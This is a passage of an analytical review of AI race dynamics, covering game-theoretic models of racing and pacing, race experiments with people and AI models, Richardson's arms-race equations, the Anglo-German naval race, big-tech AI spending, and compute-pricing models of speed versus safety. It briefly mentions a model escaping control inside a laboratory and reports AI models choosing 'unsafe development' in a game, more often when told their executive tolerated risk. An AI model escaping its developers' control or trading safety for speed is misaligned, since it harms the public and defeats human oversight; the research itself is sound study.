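Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is growing, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the first international summits on AI safety. The government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration set out to loosen the rules for AI companies. Public concern also does not show whether a government would consider a disaster worse than defeat by a rival.

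One of the seven, the philosopher Leonard Dung, had already argued against racing in a paper with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two states, in which only the order of the payoffs matters. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They then lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1. They argue that racing creates several dangers, and that making AI obey its developers would remove only one. A government could misuse an obedient AI, a state about to lose the race could start a war to avoid losing, and people could gradually hand power over to machines. They also lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A rival only slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, steal the winner's AI or sabotage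 its data centres.

With these changes, a state facing a careful rival gets 3 whether it races or holds back. If the rival races, the state still gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. A state with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race, unless its own restraint made the rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe restraint would have that effect. In July 2025 they saw no race to AGI yet, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers were still moving between countries. They feared that a state that began to race would persuade others to follow. The evidence from government investment has since become weaker, given the US administration's 2027 budget request for AI infrastructure.

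They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. They suggest that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. But that strengthens the case for restraint only if restraint makes extinction less likely, which depends on what the rival will do.

### Firms that can slow down and speed up

A racer that can watch its rival and change speed has more options than one that must choose once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms could slow AI development to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between the two. There is no danger as long as the more capable of the two firms' AIs stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that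 threshold, a disaster may strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The firms can avoid this by pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. In the model, they pace by moving along the threshold at speed g.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at only g(α − β), but without risk. In the simplest case, the hazard, or rate at which disasters arrive, is the same at any distance above the threshold. Joint pacing then beats joint racing when the hazard is at least the growth that pacing gives up,

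(1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1 a year, this is 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster each year.

That comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose together. A firm deciding alone gives up more by slowing down, because a rival that keeps racing continues to reduce its profits. The firm loses growth of (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 a year if α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the joint and individual values separate three regimes. When the hazard is below 0.05, firms that start level on the threshold cannot sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.05 and 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to a kind of average hazard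 along the racing path.

In the middle regime, the incentive to race can be small. In one example, a firm with a slight lead faces a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but the leader cannot bring that about on its own.

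The danger depends on the most capable AI, so only a firm at the front can reduce it by slowing down. Under the pacing strategy, a laggard therefore races until it catches up. The shared disaster cancels out of the laggard's decision, much as it does in Tan's model. The leader may stop and wait, but it gives up its lead by doing so.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs in the constant-hazard example fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. Firms that care more about future profits are also more willing to pace when the hazard increases with distance.

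Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. But the firms in their model never reach a finish line where the winner takes everything. A state that expects one breakthrough to bring permanent domination is closer to the case Tan describes, in which it may have no later chance to respond.

Even without a finish line, pacing depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. AI companies have internal models that are more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys its model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. The rival can respond by racing, but it cannot undo the lead.

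In the middle regime, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 0.2 a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay of up to about eight months at a hazard of 0.06, and up to about four years at 0.10. Above 0.15, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But they assume that a hidden model creates no risk until its release, so secrecy would be more dangerous than they calculate if a model escaped control inside the laboratory.

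Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's strength can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once. Here a firm can see a rival speed up and respond, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. Tan expects openness to help early in a race but do harm near the end, when a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

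### Race games with people and AI models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

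The winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only the winner faced this risk, since a player who fell behind kept all the points already earned, however recklessly either side had played. The game therefore measures how people with a rival weigh speed against a danger to themselves, not whether they ignore a disaster that would hit both racers.

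Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59 points. Two who always chose unsafe development could each expect 61 points at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

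The maximum risk may have mattered little because players could choose to run a much smaller one. When the maximum is 90 percent, playing one unsafe round out of nine carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and that one round is enough to beat a player who always chooses safety.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was a link between players' choices and their rival's last move. When two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, the odds that this player would switch to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. This fits the models in which the outcome depends on what each racer expects of the other, although the analysis cannot prove that the rival's move caused the switch.

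The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, players were more likely to switch to unsafe development the further behind they were. That result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further behind were slightly less likely to choose it again.

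In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the two-player game with seven AI models. They collected 60 sequences of play from each model and compared them with 340 from the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time.

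A model could come close to the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano's play fell almost entirely into three mostly safe ones. The rival's last move best predicted unsafe play by people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted it for GPT-5-nano.

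Instructions could reverse the effect of falling behind. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. When the researchers told it that its company's executive had a high tolerance for risk, it chose unsafe development 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place.

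It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. A model with those weaknesses could choose safe development without weighing the risk.

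## How the cost of arms slows a race

The expense of racing may slow a state down even if fear of a disaster does not. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson included this restraint in a mathematical model of arms races that he began developing during the First World War. The model describes states buying more of a weapon they already know how to build, and it leaves out accidents. It can therefore help explain how fast a race goes and whether it stops, but not how dangerous the technology is.

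### Richardson's model

Two rival states have armaments x and y, which could stand for their yearly military spending. The armaments change over time according to two equations:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h.

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's armaments grow. The state arms faster the more arms its rival has, and k is the strength of this reaction. The more it already spends on arms, the more the expense slows further growth, and α is the strength of this burden. The grievance, g, is a standing hostility that would make the state arm even against an unarmed rival. The letters l, β and h are the second state's reaction, burden and grievance.

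The first state stops adding arms when x = (ky + g)/α. If its rival then acquires one more unit, the first state eventually adds k/α units in response. The rival answers each of those with l/β units of its own, so a full round of reactions multiplies the original increase by kl/αβ. When this number is below 1, every round is smaller than the last and the race dies out. When it is above 1, every round is larger. The race therefore settles only if

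αβ > kl,

that is, if the product of the burdens exceeds the product of the reactions. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* prove the same condition by solving the equations exactly.

A race between two identical states settles only if the burden of arms, α, is greater than k, and each state then levels off at g/(α − k). Suppose that k is 0.5 and g is 10. Each state settles at 20 units of arms if the burden is 1, and at 10 if it is 1.5. If the burden is 0.4, the race never settles, and two states that start with no arms would each have about 172 units after ten years and 639 after twenty.

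A higher burden on one state can be enough to stop both from building up their arms. If the second state's burden rises from 0.4 to 1 while the first state's stays at 0.4, the product of the burdens is 0.4, which exceeds the product of the reactions, 0.25. The first state's arms then settle at 100 and the second's at 60. The richer state stops adding arms because its rival has stopped.

Cost does not remove the grievances between states. If both states scrapped all their weapons while g and h were still positive, they would start to arm again. Two states without hostile intent can also race if their reactions outweigh their burdens and they begin with enough arms to frighten each other. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggression was defensiveness of this kind.

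### What the model leaves out

Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined spending rose 45 percent, from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. If the two alliances had the same burden and the same reaction, a plot of the yearly increase against the total should give a straight line with a slope of k − α, or reaction minus burden. Richardson found a very good fit and a slope of about 0.73 a year. On this reading, reaction was much stronger than burden, and cost did not restrain the alliances.

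But the line is fitted to only four points, and other explanations fit them too. Ron Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that spending can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as the influence of an arms industry, or because both sides are responding to a third country. And instead of the burden of cost, α could equally measure how slowly a bureaucracy moves, or how quickly a state reaches a level of arms it has already decided on. An estimate of α therefore doesn't show by itself that cost held any state back.

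Later tests have given the model limited support. For a time, India and Pakistan seemed to fit it best, because their military spending from 1962 to 1997 appeared to follow a stable pattern of action and reaction. Smith reports that this pattern appeared to break down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

The main theoretical criticism of Richardson's model is that its states respond to each other's weapons at a fixed rate without making any decisions, even if this leads to ruin. Richardson knew this and described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

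### States that choose between arms and consumption

In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), the political scientist Robert Powell models states as choosing how much to arm rather than reacting in fixed ways. Two states repeatedly divide limited resources between arms and the things they value for their own sake, and each also decides whether to attack. Arming requires a state to give up consumption, so it arms only as far as the protection or the chance of conquest is worth the sacrifice. Powell identifies conditions under which neither state attacks.

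In Powell's model, a state's arms do not carry over from one period to the next, so they are more like soldiers paid by the year than a growing fleet. In James Fearon's draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), weapons accumulate, and two equal states build until neither could gain by secretly adding one more unit and attacking. How much they build depends partly on how much a small advantage in arms helps an attacker.

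In one of Fearon's examples, a unit of arms costs half of a state's resources for one round, victory in war raises the winner's resources by 80 percent in all later rounds, and each round counts for 10 percent less than the one before. If the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two forces, each state builds three units and stops. If the odds equal the square of that ratio, a small lead matters more, and each state would need six units to deter an attack. But six units cost so much that both states would rather fight at the start, at even odds, than build that many.

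Cheaper weapons change this result. When a unit costs a tenth of a round's resources instead of half, Fearon's formulas imply that each state builds eight units and neither attacks. At the higher cost, the arsenals would be smaller, but the states would go to war. In general, though, Fearon finds that the cost of arms has no clear effect on the risk of war, because lower costs also lead states to build more before they feel secure.

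These models explain why a state might stop spending while it still has money, which Richardson's equations only assume. They also treat the size of a build-up separately from its danger. But like Richardson's equations, they cover only the danger of attack and leave out the possibility that a state could cause a disaster by building carelessly.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Before the First World War, Germany tried to build a fleet large enough to force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. Under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, it aimed to have two capital ships, the largest class of warship, for every three British ones. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and far more heavily armed than any earlier battleship and made them all obsolete. Germany responded by planning to build three capital ships a year, and in 1908 raised the rate to four.

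Germany had more trouble than Britain paying for its new warships. The German central government could tax only consumption until 1913, and it borrowed the money for half of its new dreadnoughts, according to Eric Brose (2014) in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. The national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow came to doubt that Germany could afford both the largest army and the second-largest navy in Europe, and he resigned in 1909 after parliament blocked his tax increases.

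Britain already had income and wealth taxes, and its Liberal government raised more revenue through the People's Budget, which caused a constitutional crisis. 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) treats the budget as a signal that Britain could raise whatever money it needed to stay ahead. In Richardson's terms, a better tax system lowers the burden, α, because the same battleship causes less political trouble. The chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, told the German ambassador in 1908 that every Englishman would spend his last penny to keep Britain's naval supremacy.

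Britain was still ahead when war broke out in 1914. Germany had 26 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, while Britain had 45 according to 1914-1918-Online and 37 according to Brose's table. On the lower count, Germany had reached its target ratio of two to three in these ships, but both historians conclude that it had lost the race.

Money is only part of the explanation. German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 percent after 1911, but Richardson's figures show Germany's total defence budget rising by 53 percent in two years, from £62.5 million in 1911 to £95.4 million in 1913. The extra money went mainly to the army, which faced France and a recovering Russia. In 1913 Germany spent £78.3 million on its army and £23.8 million on its navy, while Britain spent £28.3 million on its army and £48.8 million on its navy. Germany's total was about a third higher than Britain's,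 but its navy received less than half as much as Britain's did.

The rival explanation is that Germany shifted its priorities from the navy to the army. Its leaders found the money for a larger army when they wanted one badly enough, and the first national taxes on wealth came in the same years. But they would not have had to choose so sharply between the two if they could have taxed as Britain did. Brose treats the cost of the army as a limit on the navy that Britain did not have. Most plausibly, both explanations are partly right. Germany's finances forced a choice, and its fear of Russia and France helped to decide against the fleet, so cost slowed the naval race even as the race on land sped up.

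The navies also reacted to each other less mechanically than the equations suggest. British planners were more concerned with France and Russia than with Germany until after 1906. German laws fixed building rates years in advance, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, could block attempts to negotiate a slower pace.

Falling behind did not make the German naval command more cautious. In October 1913 Tirpitz worried that the whole fleet policy would prove to have been in vain, and according to his biographer Patrick Kelly, he then had the fatalistic thought that Germany might have to gamble on a war. His chief aide, Eduard von Capelle, argued in May 1914 that British superiority forced Germany to stake everything on attack. The same logic appears in Fearon's example, where a state that expects the race to go badly may prefer to fight early. The parallel is limited, because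 admirals did not make the decision for war in July 1914. 1914-1918-Online denies that the naval race caused the war, but concludes that losing the race fed a panic among German leaders about their country's place in the world, which helped to bring on the war.

### Borrowing and the Soviet burden

Germany's trouble paying for its fleet fits a wider pattern. Matthew DiGiuseppe's *Guns, butter, and debt* (2015) compared military spending across countries and found that states with better access to credit spend more. Access to credit affected spending about as much as a country's type of government did. Creditworthy states also raised spending more when they faced an external threat.

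Borrowing lets a government buy arms without immediately raising taxes or cutting benefits. In the Niskanen Center's 2018 podcast *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending*, DiGiuseppe said that states that faced threats but lacked credit did not make up the shortfall in other ways. On the same podcast, the political scientist Sarah Kreps described survey experiments in which support for a war was about 16 points lower when a special tax paid for it than when the government borrowed. Voters seem to restrain spending mainly when they feel its cost directly, as they do with a tax.

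The evidence is limited because the data begin in 1980 and cover total military spending, not races between particular pairs of rivals. The factors that make lenders trust a country may also lead it to spend more on defence, regardless of its access to credit. DiGiuseppe acknowledged that access to credit had grown worldwide without producing a global arms race, and suggested that poor data might be part of the reason. A state that cannot borrow does not have to accept weakness. According to *Tightening the Belt*, a study of public debt and alliances, earlier scholars had argued that states with tight budgets join alliances to free money for spending at home.

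DiGiuseppe sees the Soviet Union as a state that could not borrow enough to keep up with the United States. Its economy was inefficient, so each additional rouble for the military reduced what the government could offer its people. This account supports the popular view that the United States won the Cold War partly by outspending its rival.

Historians disagree about how much economic strain explains Soviet concessions in the arms race. The Soviet Union had carried a heavy military burden for decades without giving up the race, and it began to make deep concessions only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Historians who emphasise his ideas about security doubt that an older, more orthodox leader would have done the same. Those who emphasise economics reply that his ideas won support because the old policy had become unaffordable. Both explanations can be partly right. An authoritarian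 government can make its people bear a high cost for a long time, so we cannot tell from the size of the burden alone when the government will stop racing.

### Why AI is easier to pay for

Unlike a battleship, a data centre can bring in revenue from the day it opens. In the example with two equal sides, suppose the burden, α, is 1 before any income, and income cancels 60 percent of it. The net burden is then 0.4, and a race that would have settled at 20 never settles. Revenue helps an AI company fund its expansion, as tax reform helped the British navy fund its own, and it also gives outsiders a reason to invest.

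The companies that build most of the data centres are spending far more than the European powers spent in any earlier arms race. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Not all of this money goes to AI, and most of it does not pay for research on the most advanced models, so the total is a better measure of the resources available to the race than of the race itself.

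Forecasts for 2027 are higher still. Bank of America estimates that the largest data centre companies could spend $1,163 billion that year, as reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That is more than three quarters of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon requested for the same year. Analysts have repeatedly underestimated this spending. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) found that they had raised their forecasts for five companies' 2027 spending by an average of 183 percent, compared with a usual revision of 33 percent.

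Customers are paying for much of this capacity. In the third quarter, sales rose by 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's and 103 percent at Google's (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Unlike a navy, Amazon has so far remained profitable while racing, with net income of $20.7 billion for the quarter.

### Whether investors will stop paying

The companies can no longer fund all their capital spending from their operations. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in operating cash and put $556.9 billion into capital spending. Patturaja Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, found that this was the first time spending had exceeded operating cash in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the five had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

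The technology companies first cut purchases of their own shares by 83 percent. They also raised outside money. Amazon alone took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Meta plans to issue $95 billion in securities with the support of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which are thus helping a customer buy the chips they profit from selling.

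王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects six large companies to spend more cash than they earn in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Until then, they will depend on investors' patience. Negative cash flow isn't the same as a loss, since a company pays for a data centre up front and earns from it over many years. But if revenue disappoints, the companies will have debts to service and chips that are rapidly going out of date.

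Some investors have begun to object. When Alphabet raised its spending plan in July, its shares fell by about 7 percent in a day. Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, said that investors had stopped asking how much a company could spend and now wanted to see a return, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. The companies indicated that they could slow their spending if necessary. In October the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Meta's shares also fell after it reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public in 2012.

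So far this pressure has changed share prices more than plans. Alphabet kept its target of $195–205 billion in October, and its shares then fell by more than 12 percent, partly because advertising revenue had disappointed. Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion. The sell-off continued in November, but AI companies could still sell shares. On 19 November Anthropic went public with an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The offering was worth more than Amazon's record quarterly capital spending, and the shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price.

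The restraint is therefore weak at present, but it could strengthen suddenly. In Richardson's model the burden grows steadily with the level of arms, but investors respond to what they expect to earn, so they may finance rising losses for years and then withdraw within weeks. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor quoted by Mint, considers the worry overblown because the growing revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are customers of the data centre companies, shows that people will pay for AI. But to the extent that these developers pay their bills with money raised from shareholders, the data centre companies' revenue also depends on investors' confidence.

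Losing private investment would also affect the race between states. The United States can race in AI at its present speed without raising taxes because investors bear the cost, but its government does not control when they stop. The $46 billion that the Trump administration requested for government-owned AI infrastructure equals about 6 percent of what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026, so Congress would have to approve a far larger sum to replace their spending.

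Increasing returns could weaken the restraint further. Smith describes an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails when each addition to a state's arsenal is worth more than the last. The stronger side then has a growing reason to invest, and its weaker rival may turn to a different technology. AI that speeds up its own development could produce increasing returns of this kind, so that the expected reward of each step would rise along with its cost.

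### Limits that money cannot quickly remove

Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity it had ordered, not because of its investors. The limit was scarcity rather than price. A company can raise billions of dollars in a day, but a data centre needs a site, a building, chips and electricity, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest.

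The effect on total spending is still small. Microsoft's cut is less than 1 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by just as much. Local and national politics could tighten the limit. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that, after the American midterm elections in November 2026, investors worried the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres. Scarcity also affects some racers more than others. 王 points out that companies with steady cash flow, good credit and long contracts can reserve sites, power and chips in advance, which leaves less for their competitors.

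Slowing a race reduces the risk of a disaster only if developers use the extra time to learn enough about safety, and neither a power shortage nor a fall in share prices makes them do so. An investor who wants an earlier return may even press a company to release a product sooner, and a company with less money must choose whether to cut spending on speed or on safety. Late data centres postponed part of Microsoft's spending, but the delay did not require the company to test its systems for longer.

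## How a limited budget is divided between speed and safety

A developer whose budget shrinks must spend less on speed, safety or both. The race becomes safer only if the lost speed reduces risk more than the lost safety work increases it. This depends mainly on how much harder safety becomes as the technology grows more powerful, and on how many developers are racing. Most models of this choice are about companies.

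### Buying safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute at a price of r per unit and split it in two. Each developer uses an amount X_p to improve its AI's performance, p, and an amount X_s to make a disaster less likely. Performance is

p = B·X_p^β,

where B is the developer's productivity and β measures how strongly extra compute raises performance. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its performance. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three.

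The odds that a developer does not cause a disaster are

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here A is productivity in safety work, α measures how strongly extra compute improves the odds, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds unless the developer also does more safety work. At θ = 0, performance does not affect safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low for self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy one unless it is both capable and safe.

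Odds of 4 to 1 mean that a developer has an 80 percent chance of not causing a disaster. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause one, whether or not it wins. Two developers with odds of 4 to 1 therefore avoid disaster 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which leaves a risk of 36 percent. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and everyone pays d if there is one. A developer's expected payoff is

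σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p),

where σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster and q is the developer's chance of winning. All developers choose their two amounts of compute at the same time, and only once.

### When dearer compute makes a race safer

Suppose a developer doubles its work on both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^α, while the extra performance divides them by 2^(θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1, they rise to about 4.8 to 1 when θ is 0.5 and fall to about 3.4 to 1 when θ is 1.5. If two identical developers do this, the risk of disaster falls from 36 percent to 32 percent in the first case and rises to 41 percent in the second. The odds stay the same when θ equals α/β, which is 1 here.

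Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ is greater than the same value, α/β.

The doubling example assumes a fixed split between safety and performance, but developers can change the split when the price of compute changes. The break-even value stays the same because, at any given odds, the amount a developer wants to spend on each use does not depend on that price. If the price halves, the same money buys twice as much compute for each use, and the odds move in the direction just calculated. Developers then adjust their split, which makes the change smaller. For two identical developers who lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0), the model's equilibrium conditions give these results.

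| Price of compute | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | odds 3.5, risk 39% | odds 4.3, risk 34% |
| Original | odds 4.0, risk 36% | odds 4.0, risk 36% |
| Halved | odds 4.5, risk 33% | odds 3.7, risk 38% |

When the price of compute halves and θ is 1.5, each developer buys slightly more than twice as much compute for safety and 1.8 times as much for performance, but the risk still goes up. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety research and moved its budget towards safety, while its systems became more dangerous.

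Jensen and colleagues vary only the price, but their formulas also cover an equal cap on the compute of two identical developers. A cap low enough to constrain them also makes them safer when θ exceeds α/β and less safe when θ is below it. In this model, a smaller budget improves safety only where extra performance reduces safety faster than extra compute can restore it.

Doubling the price of compute changes the risk in the table by only two or three percentage points, because the higher price applies to safety work as well as to performance. If only performance compute doubled in price, the risk would fall to 33 percent at θ = 0.5 and to 30 percent at θ = 1.5. Raising only that price would be a better policy for any positive θ, but it is hard to do because both kinds of work run on the same chips and genuine safety research can also make an AI more capable.

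In a summary of *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and expects more from discounts for developers that pass a safety audit, which would reward the safety work itself.

### Subsidising one developer

A seller or a government can also make prices differ between developers. Jensen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which sold it computing capacity. A state that subsidises its own industry has much the same effect.

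A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as the subsidiser likes. Its rivals become practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and use its subsidised compute for safety. This works only if the developer wants performance just to win. If it also values more powerful AI for its own sake, or wants it sooner, it will keep pushing for performance after its rivals have dropped out.

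A small subsidy can reduce safety. Unless θ is low, safety declines at first as one developer's price falls, and improves only once the price is very low. A government that can afford only a moderate subsidy might therefore do better to give none.

The effect of a subsidy on safety depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one twice as good as the other at turning compute into performance, and a subsidy that halves the price for whoever receives it. When θ is moderately high, subsidising the more productive developer gives the safest result, because a longer lead reduces some of the competitive pressure on it. Subsidising the other would narrow the gap and give both more reason to neglect safety. At still higher values of θ, it is best to give no subsidy. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap mainly pushes the weaker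 one to neglect it. Subsidising the weaker developer is then safer than subsidising the stronger, at least if either can cause a disaster.

In the model, a subsidy should go to the more careful developer only in some cases. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster. If one developer thinks safety is almost free, it is better to subsidise a rival that expects safety to be expensive. If their beliefs differ only moderately, subsidising the less careful developer can be safer.

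Something similar happens when the developers disagree about how costly a disaster would be. In an example where one developer puts the cost twice as high as the other does, the subsidy improves safety more at every value of θ if it goes to the less worried developer. That developer is more likely to cut corners under pressure from a rival and gives up more safety when it falls behind, so relieving the pressure on it has a larger effect. With different productivity in safety and performance, the result reverses at high values of θ.

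Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with a formula, so they computed equilibria for many combinations of values and accepted a claim about subsidies if it held in all of them. This does not prove that the claims always hold. The analysis also leaves out the possibility that a developer enters the race or quits, which a large subsidy to its rival might well cause.

### When more resources make firms safer

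In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of a budget depends on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it also depends on the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of disaster once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below a critical level, but raises that risk if there are more firms.

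Below the critical number, a firm expects to benefit when AGI arrives, but above it, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. The firm may therefore as well take part and hope to win.

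A simple race, which is not taken from the paper, shows how the effect of resources can change sign at this point. Each of N firms has resources R and puts a share φ of them into speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of φR a year, and if it gets there first, it causes a disaster with probability φ. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. With R at 0.1, a firm that put everything into speed would need ten years on average to reach AGI. With R at 1, it would need one year. In equilibrium, every firm chooses the φ that solves

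(1 − 4φ)(0.1/R + Nφ) = φ − (N + 1)φ²,

which gives the following risks of disaster.

| Number of firms | R = 0.1 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% |

Two firms expect to gain from AGI, and their impatience for those gains pushes them towards speed. When both have ten times the resources, AGI will come soon in any case, so they have less to gain by hurrying and put a larger share of their resources into safety.

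With five firms, each will probably miss the prize and still face the danger. Each would therefore prefer AGI to come later, which gives it a reason to go slowly. Extra resources weaken that reason, because the other four firms will then reach AGI soon whatever one firm does. Each firm shifts towards speed to improve its chance of winning the prize. With three firms, the expected value of AGI is exactly zero, and resources make no difference to the risk.

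The critical number depends on how bad a disaster would be. In this example it is 2 + 1/D, where D is each firm's loss from a disaster divided by the value of the prize. If D is 10, the critical number is 2.1, and extra resources make any race between three or more firms more dangerous. Nobody knows where the real AI industry stands relative to this number, and companies that disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether they want the race to end.

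The finding complicates the case for restricting compute, because when there are few competitors, a tighter limit could make firms less safe by forcing them to cut back on safety too. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and capability. But government support could do harm if it attracts enough new firms to push the industry above the critical number.

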